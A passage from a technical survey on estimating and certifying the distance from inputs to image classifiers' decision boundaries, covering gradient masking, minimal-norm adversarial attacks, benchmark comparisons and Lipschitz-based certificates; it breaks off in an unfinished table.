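In the proof, let $p$ be the boundary point closest to $x$, at distance $r$. The shortest path from $x$ to $p$ meets the boundary at a right angle, so it runs along the gradient at $p$. The search uses the gradient at $x$ instead, but if $x$ is close enough to $p$, the two gradients differ by at most a small angle $\alpha$. A small enough piece of the boundary around $p$ lies inside a slab that extends a distance $\beta r$ to each side of the flat surface tangent to the boundary at $p$. A path from $x$ that comes out on the far side of the slab must have crossed the boundary. It has then moved $(1+\beta)r$ perpendicular to the slab, so its length is at most $(1+\beta)r/\cos\alpha$. Choosing $\beta=\cos2\alpha$ keeps the exit point within the region where the slab contains the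 boundary, and since $1+\cos2\alpha=2\cos^2\alpha$, the length is then at most $2r\cos\alpha$.

The factor $\rho=2\cos\alpha$ falls from 2 when $\alpha$ is zero toward $\sqrt2$ as $\alpha$ approaches 45 degrees. A larger angle gives a better factor because it makes the slab thinner, so the argument needs a flatter boundary.

The width of the neighbourhood depends on the size of the gradient and on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose norm is the strongest curvature in any direction. The largest width $\sigma$ that Brau and colleagues could guarantee, reached at $\rho\approx1.46$, is about 0.135 times the smallest gradient norm near the boundary divided by the largest Hessian norm there. A single point near the boundary where the gradient almost vanishes can therefore make the guaranteed width almost zero. For a linear classifier, the Hessian is zero and the neighbourhood is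 unlimited.

Nobody knows these two quantities for a typical deep network, so Brau and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ from data. In a random 60% of the test images, they found the smallest distance at which $t$ exceeded $\rho d$. For a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and $\rho\approx1.46$, the estimate was 0.13. An image outside the sample could have $t > \rho d$ at a smaller distance. The values used for $d$ also came from searches, which give upper bounds on the true distance, so better searches could lower the estimate of $\sigma$ but not raise it.

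In the journal version of *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) tested $t/\rho$ as a lower bound on the distance for images within the estimated neighbourhood. The bound failed for one of 852 CIFAR-10 images (0.12%) and four of 745 traffic signs (0.54%). These failures are rare, but they mean that $t/\rho$ is not a certificate. The theorem also assumes a score with derivatives of every order, which a ReLU network does not have. Brau and colleagues argue that the network can be treated as a rounded version of a smooth function, but that function may have a very large Hessian wherever a ReLU switches on or off.

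The preprint and the journal version both report average distances for the CIFAR-10 network. They compare the line search with DeepFool, which applies the first-order estimate repeatedly, and with a penalty search, which minimizes the size of the change plus a penalty for leaving the decision unchanged. The journal version averages only over images within 0.5 of the boundary.

| Method | 2022 average | 2023 average, images within 0.5 |
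|---|---|---|
| Line search along the gradient | 1.09 | 0.483 |
| DeepFool | 0.72 | 0.346 |
| Penalty search | 0.49 | 0.289 |
| Closest point found by any method | not reported | 0.283 |

In the 2022 figures, the line search went 2.2 times as far on average as the penalty search, so Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's average of 1.06 did not carry over to this larger network. Close to the boundary the line search did better, as expected from the theorem, but it still went 1.7 times as far as the closest known point. The corresponding ratio was about 1.25 for handwritten digits, 1.4 for traffic signs and 1.5 for small images of clothing.

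### Correcting for curvature

Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion does not improve the estimate for a ReLU network. The logits are piecewise linear, so their Hessian at $x$ is zero even if the gradient changes abruptly a short distance away.

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2018) avoided this problem by measuring how much the gradient of the training loss changes over a step of finite length. It found much less curvature in networks fine-tuned on adversarial examples. The paper also compared a one-step attack, which uses a single gradient, with a 20-step attack that recomputes the gradient each time. Both could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. A single gradient was a poor guide to how the loss changes around an image in an ordinary 18-layer ResNet, which kept 38.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the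 one-step attack but only 0.2% under the 20-step attack. It was a fairly good guide after fine-tuning, when the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

If curvature makes a network fragile, then reducing it should help. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss $\ell$ proportional to

$$\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $h$ is the step length and $z$ is a direction in which they expected high curvature. With pixel changes of up to 8 steps, accuracy under the 20-step attack rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for training on adversarial examples. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. Their theoretical bounds on the distance have the same square-root form as the lower limit that Entesari and colleagues later derived, but they assume that the loss is exactly quadratic near the input. They therefore explain why curvature matters without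 certifying anything about a real network.

A certificate needs a limit on the curvature everywhere the input might go. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, computed such limits for networks with smooth activation functions, and used them to find boundary points that are provably the closest. For a chosen number $\eta$, their method minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|z-x\|_2^2+\eta\,g(z)$$

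over all inputs $z$. The squared distance curves upwards equally in every direction. If $\eta$ is small enough, the curvature of $\eta g$ cannot outweigh it, so the sum is shaped like a bowl and ordinary gradient descent finds its lowest point. At any boundary point $g(z)$ is zero and the sum is just half the squared distance from $x$. Half the squared boundary distance is therefore at least as large as the minimum, and the method looks for the $\eta$ that makes this lower bound as large as possible. If the lowest point happens to lie on the boundary, no boundary point is closer.

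Singla and Feizi tried this on handwritten digits, using sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per layer.

| Layers | Provably closest point found, ordinary training | Provably closest point found, curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24% of images | 44.17% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 22.59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 19.53% |

"Closest" here usually means closest on the boundary with the class that has the second-highest logit, the default comparison class. The boundary with another class could be nearer. The penalty lowered the two-layer network's accuracy by half a percentage point and the four-layer network's by three points.

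Without the penalty, the average certified radius fell from 0.485 for the two-layer network to 0.0045 for the four-layer network. The bound on the curvature multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, so it becomes looser with each added layer. The smaller radius therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the four-layer network's boundary was a hundred times closer.

Entesari and colleagues tightened the layer-by-layer calculation and extended it to convolutional and residual networks, but depth and ordinary training remained a problem. They report a certified robust accuracy of zero for an ordinarily trained six-layer network on CIFAR-10, at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Penalizing the curvature raised this to 52.1%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 62%. For a convolutional network, the same penalty raised certified robust accuracy from zero to 49.5% but reduced ordinary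 accuracy from 80.0% to 61.2%.

Their upper limit on the distance can also prove that an adversarial example exists, without a search for one. In another six-layer network, with 56.2% ordinary accuracy, it did so for 645 of 10,000 test images at the same radius, so robust accuracy was at most 49.7%. The lower limit on the distance certified that robust accuracy was at least 47.2%. An ordinary iterative attack reduced accuracy to 48.5%, a tighter upper limit than 49.7%.

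### Masked gradients

Anything that shrinks the gradient, including saturated softmax probabilities, makes the first-order estimate larger, whether or not the boundary has moved. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines a masked gradient as one that does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and contrasts it with true robustness, where the boundary is farther away. Training methods that penalize large gradients can raise the first-order estimate directly, so a higher estimate after such training is weak evidence of greater robustness.

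Masking can arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks that detect whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. For all 1,000 correctly classified bubbles in one test, the loss gradient of an ordinarily trained 20-layer ResNet was exactly zero at the first step of the attack. The network's softmax probabilities were so close to 1 and 0 that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to those values. A linear classifier trained on the same data never had this problem. The zeros first appeared at the softmax layer, and a different loss function avoided them. Computing the first-order estimate from logits also avoids this kind of masking.

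Using logits does not help if the saturation is deeper in the network. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) gives the example of an ordinary, vulnerable network whose input pixel values are first rounded up to the next multiple of 1/255. The output is constant between multiples, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the first-order estimate is infinite. Images stored with 8 bits per pixel value already contain only these multiples, so the rounding does not change how the network classifies them.

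Goodfellow criticized CLEVER, a method that samples gradients around an input to estimate a lower bound on its boundary distance. On a step function, sampling more points does not fix the estimate, because nearly all of them have a zero gradient. Replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp makes the function continuous, but random samples will still almost always miss the ramps. Sigmoid units inside a network can have a similar effect when they saturate and the computer rounds their slopes to zero.

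Masking can also make the estimate too small. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence has a loss surface full of spikes, and on the side of a spike the gradient is large but is a poor guide to where the boundary is. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) repeats a classification by Athalye and colleagues that covers both problems: gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that depend on randomness in the model, and gradients too small or too large to use.

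The same paper gives two tests for healthy gradients. Multi-step attacks should do better than single-step ones, and attacks that use gradients should do better than those that do not. Failing either test suggests that the first-order estimate is unreliable, but passing both does not make it accurate. The ordinary ResNet studied by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues passed the first test, but the huge gap between its results under one-step and 20-step attacks was itself a sign of strong curvature.

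A search that uses no gradients can show whether the boundary really moved. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's predicted class. The paper tested it on defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softmax outputs of a first and leaves little usable gradient for gradient-based attacks. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack found adversarial examples at fairly similar distances with and without distillation.

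## Searching for the closest adversarial example

Since an adversarial example gives only an upper bound on the boundary distance, a weak search makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Defensive distillation, for example, seemed to cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced stronger searches, which found adversarial examples for every image tried on distilled networks.

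A weak search can also rank the robustness of two classifiers in the wrong order. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran three searches on three classifiers of handwritten digits. One classifier had ordinary training, Madry and colleagues trained another on adversarial examples, and Rony and colleagues trained the third on adversarial examples from their own search, DDN. The table shows the accuracy each classifier appears to keep under each search at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.5.

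| Search | Ordinary network | Madry network | DDN-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81.8% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner penalty search | 42.1% | 73.0% | 88.0% |
| DDN | 45.2% | 69.9% | 87.6% |
| Smallest change from any of the three | 40.8% | 67.3% | 87.2% |

With DeepFool alone, the Madry network appears slightly more robust than the DDN-trained one. In the combined result, the Madry network is 20 points behind, and the ordinary network appears only half as robust as it did with DeepFool alone.

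### DeepFool: repeating the tangent step

DeepFool repeats the first-order step from each new point until the predicted class changes. With more than two classes, each step moves toward whichever other class has the nearest estimated boundary at that point.

A classifier with score difference $g(x)=x_1x_2$ chooses class 1 where the product is positive, so its decision boundary consists of the two axes. The closest boundary point to the starting point (3, 4) is (0, 4), at distance 3. Each step of the search adds $-g\,\nabla g/\|\nabla g\|_2^2$ to the current point.

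| Steps taken | Point | Score | Gradient | Length of next step | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 12 | (4, 3) | 12/5 = 2.4 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.08, 2.56) | 2.76 | (2.56, 1.08) | 2.76/2.78 ≈ 1.00 | 2.4 |
| 2 | (0.16, 2.17) | 0.35 | (2.17, 0.16) | 0.35/2.18 ≈ 0.16 | 3.37 |

The score is still positive after two steps. A third step reaches (0.001, 2.16), and increasing the total change by 2% then moves the point across the axis, about 3.59 from the start. The first-order estimate of 2.4 was too small, and DeepFool's distance of 3.59 is almost 20% too large.

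The excess comes from the first step. Only $x_1$ has to change, but the gradient at (3, 4) also has a large component along $x_2$, so the step lowered both coordinates. Later gradients point almost straight at the vertical axis, but the procedure does not undo the earlier movement in $x_2$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare the two-class version to Newton's method for solving equations, which is designed to find any zero of a function, not the one nearest its starting point. They describe the algorithm as greedy and do not claim that it finds the minimum.

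DeepFool's advantage is speed. In the DeepFool paper's tests on a small digit classifier, it took 110 milliseconds per image, while the penalty search of Szegedy and colleagues took over four seconds and returned slightly larger changes.

### Trading size against a penalty

Carlini and Wagner minimize the size of the change and the score difference together. For two classes, and for $\ell_2$, their objective is

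$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(g(x+\delta),\,0\big),$$

where the weight $c$ sets the price of leaving the decision unchanged. In the example, a weight of 1 puts the minimum at (1.33, 3.33), which is still in class 1. Any weight of 1.5 or more puts it at (0, 4), the closest boundary point. With many classes, they choose a target class and replace $g$ with the highest other logit minus the target's logit. Repeating the search for every target and keeping the smallest change gives an estimate of the boundary distance.

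The right weight for the penalty is not known in advance. If it is too small, the search ends without a change of class. If it is too large, the first steps of gradient descent reduce the penalty regardless of distance, and the search can settle on a needlessly large change. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search for the smallest weight that works. On handwritten digits, in 70% of cases the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance at the best weight, and in 98% it was within 30%. When Rony and colleagues ran the method on digits, the best weight varied between images from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000, so one weight cannot work well for a whole test set.

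Carlini and Wagner tried seven forms of the penalty, and the best produced changes about a third the size of the worst. Penalties built on softmax probabilities did badly because softmax saturates. For one of them, the average gradient was $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, so a weight large enough to start the search was roughly 500,000 times too large by the end. The logit difference changes almost linearly between the two images, so a single weight can work throughout.

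Setting each pixel to $\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)$, where $w$ is a new, unrestricted variable, keeps its value between 0 and 1, so the image stays valid. The search also runs from several random starting points near the image to avoid poor solutions.

All this takes a great deal of computation. On 1,000 digits, Rony and colleagues counted an average of 54,007 gradient computations per image.

### Adjusting a radius

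DDN, short for "decoupled direction and norm", does not use the weight. At each iteration, it adds a step of set length along the gradient of the loss to the current change, then rescales the result to a new radius. The new radius is 5% smaller than the previous one if the current image is already adversarial and 5% larger if not.

Near the solution, the search alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One 5% increase and one 5% decrease multiply the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the search keeps testing slightly smaller changes. On the digits, 100 iterations produced an average change of 1.46, compared with 1.40 for the full penalty search, which used 54,007 gradients. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN took under ten minutes and produced an average change of 0.38, while the penalty search took over 35 hours and averaged 0.47.

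DDN works only for $\ell_2$. It rescales each change to an exact size, which suits $\ell_2$ but works poorly under norms that favour changing few pixels. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces FMN, which treats the radius as a maximum and, after each gradient step, shrinks the change only if it exceeds that maximum. This extends the method to $\ell_1$, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_0$, which counts the coordinates that change.

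FMN also uses the logit difference as its loss, which saturates less than DDN's cross-entropy, and it chooses the first radius better. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets the radius to the size of the current change plus a first-order estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary, which would make the first radius 2.4 in the example. Once it has found one, it adjusts the radius by percentages that shrink over the run, which damps the oscillation around the boundary.

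### FAB: pulling back towards the original

FAB ("fast adaptive boundary"), which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed to repair DeepFool, starts from the same tangent but uses it twice. It finds the closest point on the linearized boundary to the current point, as DeepFool does, and also the closest point on it to the original input. The next point is a weighted average,

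$$x^{(k+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,P\big(x^{(k)}\big)+\alpha\,P\big(x^{(0)}\big),$$

where $P$ projects onto the linearized boundary and $x^{(0)}$ is the original. The weight $\alpha$ depends on how far each of the two points has to move, and Croce and Hein cap it at 0.1 or less. In practice FAB also steps slightly past the tangent, so as to cross the true boundary sooner.

In the example, the second projection undoes the unnecessary drop in $x_2$ that DeepFool did not correct. Near the vertical axis, the tangent is almost the line $x_1=0$, and the point on that line closest to (3, 4) is (0, 4). Each pull toward the projection therefore moves the search up the axis.

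When the class changes, FAB records the adversarial example, moves a tenth of the way back to the original input and continues. At the end, it searches the line between the original and the closest adversarial example it found for one that is closer still.

DeepFool projects onto the linearized boundary and then clips any pixel outside the valid range, which can leave the point short of that boundary. FAB instead finds the closest point that is both on the linearized boundary and within the valid range, in about the time it takes to sort the pixels. If no such point exists, FAB moves to the corner of the valid range nearest the boundary. Croce and Hein added FAB's changes to DeepFool in stages on a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, and each addition lowered the classifier's measured accuracy under attack.

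### Searching with labels alone

A decision-based search, such as the Boundary Attack, uses only the model's predicted class. Without a gradient to follow from the original image, it has to start from an image that the model assigns to a different class, such as random noise or a photograph of something else. A binary search along the line between that image and the original then finds a first boundary point.

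From there the Boundary Attack moves along the boundary. It proposes a small random step that keeps the distance to the original roughly constant, followed by a small step towards the original, and accepts the result only if the class is still wrong. A later method, HopSkipJump, instead estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It tries many tiny random changes around the boundary point, checks which side each one falls on, then averages the changes on one side and subtracts those on the other. The search moves in the resulting direction into the wrong class, then returns to the boundary by another binary search towards the original.

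The result of the search can depend on its starting point. Suppose the search in the example starts from (6, −1), which is in class 2. The line from there to the original at (3, 4) crosses the boundary at (5.4, 0), on the horizontal axis. Moving along that axis towards the original leads to (3, 0), at distance 4, where every small move along the boundary increases the distance. The search therefore never reaches the true minimum, which is on the other axis at distance 3.

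Researchers often judge these methods by speed. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) compares a new attack with HopSkipJump and others by the share of ImageNet photographs they get misclassified at a fixed radius, such as 0.05 in $\ell_\infty$, and by the mean and median number of queries. These figures measure how many queries a search needs to get within a chosen radius, but not how close it would eventually come to the boundary distance.

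### One search, every radius

The most common attacks search within a fixed radius instead of looking for the closest adversarial example. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the gradient of the loss and moves the image back inside the radius whenever a step takes it outside. This is an easier problem because projection can easily enforce a limit on the size of the perturbation, but cannot enforce a change of class. However, the result for each image is only whether the attack found an adversarial example within that radius.

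A minimal-distance search returns a distance for each image, so one run gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against radius. Testing another radius only requires recounting the images whose distances exceed it. Because each distance is an upper bound on the true minimum, the curve lies on or above the true one.

Croce and Hein timed PGD and FAB on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 100 random starts each. PGD took 31,900 seconds to cover five radii in $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$, while FAB covered them all in a single run of 12,093 seconds. PGD could save some of that time by skipping images for which it had already found an adversarial example at a smaller radius.

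The ranking of defences can change with the radius at which they are tested. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack, the standard fixed-radius test, which runs four attacks in turn. As they varied the $\ell_2$ radius, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. The ranking also changed with the norm. The defence that ranked first under $\ell_\infty$, the norm used in its training, was in the bottom half under $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$.

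To save effort, Scionis and colleagues also propose rejecting a new defence if a quick search already puts its curve below that of an established defence after a thorough search, since further searching can only lower the new defence's curve. This rule is sound for choosing between defences on present evidence, but it does not prove that the new defence is less robust. The established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a better search might lower it further.

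### Comparing searches at equal cost

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but each uses its own models, settings and running times. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions. Each could make at most 2,000 queries per image, with every forward or backward pass through the network counted as one query. The targets were five CIFAR-10 classifiers and four ImageNet classifiers, some with defences and some without. The benchmark recorded the smallest adversarial change that an attack produced at any point in its run, even if the attack returned a later, larger one.

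The benchmark also included fixed-radius attacks. It doubled the radius after a failure and halved it after a success until it had bracketed the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded, then narrowed the range by binary search, all within the 2,000 queries.

The score compares each attack with the best distance that any attack found for each image. Cinà and colleagues define it through areas under the accuracy curves, but it reduces to averages. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the largest of the best-known distances on a given model, $b$ the average of those distances over correctly classified images, and $a$ the attack's own average, counting any distance above $\varepsilon_0$ as $\varepsilon_0$. The score is then

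$$\frac{\varepsilon_0-a}{\varepsilon_0-b}.$$

The score equals 100% if the attack matches the best-known distance on every image. High scores can be misleading, because a few very robust images can raise $\varepsilon_0$ and push all the scores up. If $\varepsilon_0$ is five times $b$, an attack whose distances are all 20% too large still scores at least 95%.

On CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$, DDN and a converted version of APGD (PGD with automatic step sizes) tied for first with 92.9%, and FMN scored 90.8%. DeepFool was among the worst, with 40.6% in its better implementation. It used only about 510 of its 2,000 queries because it stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary. Under $\ell_\infty$, a version of APGD that aims at several target classes led with 97.6%, and DeepFool scored 46.8%. Under $\ell_0$, σ-zero, an attack designed for that norm, led with 98.4%, and under $\ell_1$, PDPGD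 led with 93.2%.

Neither FAB nor the penalty search reached the top five under any norm, probably partly because of the budget. The penalty search normally uses tens of thousands of gradients, and Cinà and colleagues had to shorten it to fit the budget. FAB needs three passes per iteration, and some implementations of both methods make an extra backward pass to get the gradient of a logit difference. The ranking of searches depends on how long they run and on what they attack. In Croce and Hein's own tests, which allowed 100 random starts, FAB did best. Across 30 combinations of model (digit or CIFAR-10) and $\ell_2$ radius, average robust accuracy was 35.6% under FAB, compared with 44.9% under PGD, 45.1% under the penalty search and 56.1% under DeepFool. On a subset of ImageNet, however, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$.

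No attack in AttackBench reached 100%, so none found the smallest change for every image. Scionis and colleagues built on this by combining attacks. They ran seven minimal-distance attacks on 30 defended classifiers, with random restarts and with runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. They used 17 of the classifiers to build combinations step by step, each time choosing the addition that most reduced the gap to the best known distances per query. They then tested the combinations on the other 13.

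It is better to divide a query budget among attacks that succeed on images where the others do poorly than to run the attacks that perform best individually. The $\ell_2$ combination used three other attacks and left out DDN, although DDN was in the pool and was the joint leader under $\ell_2$ in AttackBench. A short run can be enough for an attack to be useful in a combination. FMN received only 100 or 200 queries per run in the $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ combinations.

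With 12,000 queries per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's score on all 13 classifiers under $\ell_1$, 12 under $\ell_2$ and 10 under $\ell_\infty$. This comparison favours them somewhat, because the best-known distances come from the same pool of searches, and Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve from about ten radii. A comparison at AutoAttack's own standard radius is harder on them:

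| Norm | Classifiers on which the combination matched or beat AutoAttack | Average robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack's figure |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| $\ell_2$ | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The largest gap was on an ImageNet classifier trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 3, its accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. AutoAttack used only about 2,200 queries per image, but even with 4,000 queries the combination reduced accuracy to 16.8%. Under $\ell_\infty$, the norm that most defences and attacks have focused on, the fixed-radius test was still slightly better at the radius it was designed to test.

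### Why searches stop short

Some failures are easy to detect. A search that may make changes of any size should succeed on every image, because any valid image that the classifier puts in another class is an acceptable answer, so a success rate below 100% is a fault of the search. In Rony and colleagues' test of an ordinary network, DeepFool failed on about a quarter of the digits. In AttackBench, the worst implementation of an attack that has to start from an adversarial point succeeded on only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images.

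An attack's implementation can matter as much as its algorithm. Under $\ell_1$, APGD scored 90.9% in the original implementation but about 26% in another software library, whose default of five random starts used up the queries before the attack had tried smaller radii. On ImageNet under $\ell_2$, a version of APGD that used a loss based on ratios of logit differences scored 95.9%, while a version that used cross-entropy scored 36.2%.

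A search that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can stop when that gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein examined a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 whose logits were so large that this happened at correctly classified images. PGD left the network with 90.2% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Dividing every logit by a million, which changes no decision, reduced accuracy under PGD to 12.9%, and larger steps reduced it to 2.5%. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without such adjustments, because the scale of the logits cancels in the first-order formula.

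Local minima are harder to notice, because the search succeeds and returns a plausible distance. In the example, a search that ends at (3, 0) has found a boundary point, and no small move improves it. The usual remedy is random restarts, and the improvement from them gives some idea of how much a single run misses. When Croce and Hein went from 10 starts to 100, FAB's average robust accuracy fell by less than a percentage point under $\ell_2$ but from 33.3% to 29.5% under $\ell_1$, so 10 starts were clearly too few for $\ell_1$. A figure that stops changing as restarts are added is more reassuring, but every restart may be missing the same closer point.

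Even the best-known distance is only an upper bound, and its accuracy depends on the searches used to find it. AttackBench and the combinations of Scionis and colleagues use only gradient-based searches. A defence that hides its gradients could cause every search in the pool to miss much closer adversarial examples, and all of them would then score well against a best-known distance that is far too large. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not evaluate such defences faithfully, and suggest adding searches that use no gradients.

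## Certified distance from Lipschitz constants

A search for adversarial examples can only give an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, however long it runs. Proving that no adversarial example exists within some distance requires a limit on how fast the network's scores can change, such as a Lipschitz constant. Once this constant is known, one pass through the network gives a certified radius.

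### The basic certificate

Suppose the vector of logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ in $\ell_2$, so that $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le L\|\delta\|_2$ for every input and every change. If the logit margin at $x$ is $M$, then no change smaller than

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can alter the decision.

To prove this, take any change $\delta$ that ties the winning class $i$ with a rival $j$. Let $a$ be the amount by which $f_i$ falls and $b$ the amount by which $f_j$ rises. The gap between them was at least $M$, so $a+b\ge M$. For any two numbers, $(a+b)^2\le 2(a^2+b^2)$, because the right side exceeds the left by $(a-b)^2$. The logits as a whole moved by at least $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ and by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. Therefore

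$$M\ \le\ a+b\ \le\ \sqrt2\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\ \le\ \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

As in the earlier calculation for logit space, the $\sqrt2$ arises because the smallest change that ties the two logits splits the margin equally between them. If the margin is 2, the top logit falls by 1 and the other rises by 1, so the logit vector moves by $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.41$. If the logit vector has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the input must move at least as far, and the certified radius is 1.41. If we knew only that each logit separately had a constant of 1, each could change by as much as the input moves, and the certified radius would be only 1.

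Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, state the certificate for other norms. If $L$ is the constant in the norm that measures the change, the factor $\sqrt2$ becomes 2 for $\ell_\infty$ and 1 for $\ell_1$. The same margin of 2 would give a radius of 1 in $\ell_\infty$ and 2 in $\ell_1$.

Multiplying the logits by a constant cannot increase the certified radius. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that this changes the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, which cancels in the radius.

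A Lipschitz constant $L_{ij}$ for the difference $f_i-f_j$ gives a certified radius of $(f_i-f_j)/L_{ij}$ against class $j$, without the factor of $\sqrt2$. This radius is often larger, because $L_{ij}$ is never more than $\sqrt2L$ and can be much less. For example, adding the same steep function to every logit raises $L$ but leaves the differences between logits, and therefore the decisions, unchanged.

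### The largest gradient nearby

A constant that holds for all inputs has to cover the steepest place anywhere, which may be far from $x$. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, needed only the gradients inside a ball around the input. They proved that the decision cannot change within

$$\max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{\ \min_{j\neq i}\ \frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\max_{y\in B(x,R)}\|\nabla f_i(y)-\nabla f_j(y)\|_q}\,,\ \ R\ \right\},$$

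where $B(x,R)$ is the set of inputs within distance $R$ of $x$. The fraction is the first-order estimate with one alteration: the largest gradient in the ball replaces the gradient at $x$.

The proof integrates the slope of the score difference along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. By Hölder's inequality, the size of the slope at each point is at most the dual norm of the gradient there times $\|\delta\|_p$. If the line stays inside the ball, the total decrease in the score difference is therefore at most the largest gradient norm in the ball times $\|\delta\|_p$. The certified distance cannot exceed $R$, because nothing is known about gradients outside the ball. A larger $R$ raises this limit but may include points with larger gradients, so the best $R$ is usually the one at which the two terms are equal.

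The formula is exact for linear classifiers. For the curved functions used earlier to test the first-order estimate, it gives:

| Score difference | Input | First-order estimate | Certified radius | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2-1$ | 2 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 1 |
| $\sqrt x-1$ | 4 | 4 | 2.47 | 3 |
| $1-t-90t^2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.072 | 0.1 |
| $e^{-t}$ | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | no boundary |

In the third row, the slope at the input is 1, but the steepest slope within distance $R$ of the input is $1+180R$. Setting $R=1/(1+180R)$ gives $R \approx 0.072$.

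For a real network, the hard part is finding or bounding the largest gradient. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a formula for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, and noted that the work increases rapidly with more layers. Their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than bounds for the whole input space, and the certified radius grows by the same factor. They gave a reason to expect this gap: an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes, and a global constant would describe only the transitions.

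### CLEVER: sampling the gradient

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the difficult maximization with sampling, which made the local formula usable on large image classifiers. To compute their score, CLEVER, they draw batches of random points in the ball and keep the largest gradient norm from each batch. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the batch maxima of a quantity with a finite upper limit tend to follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which ends at that limit. CLEVER fits this distribution to the batch maxima and uses its upper endpoint as the estimate of the largest gradient norm in the ball.

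The result estimates a lower bound but is not guaranteed to be one. If the steepest part of the ball is small, every batch may miss it, which would make the fitted ceiling too low and the radius too large. For example, if the steep part fills a millionth of the ball, 200 batches of 1,024 points have only about a one in five chance of hitting it at least once.

Weng and colleagues reported that CLEVER scores agreed well with the distances that strong attacks found. They also reported that defensive distillation raised the scores, although on other networks the Boundary Attack had found adversarial examples at similar distances with and without distillation. Goodfellow objected that masked gradients make the scores misleading, for example when a staircase function rounds the pixel values.

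In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that they compute gradients of logits, which avoids softmax saturation, and that random sampling is likely to include points outside small regions of masked gradients. For the staircase, they argued that CLEVER is a tool for a network's own designers, who know about the staircase. A designer can run the staircase in the forward pass but treat it as the identity function when computing gradients, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation. They tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with two gradient-masking transformations of the input. The table shows average $\ell_2$ scores against the class with the second-highest logit and against a random class.

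| Input transformation | CLEVER, runner-up | CLEVER, random class |
|---|---|---|
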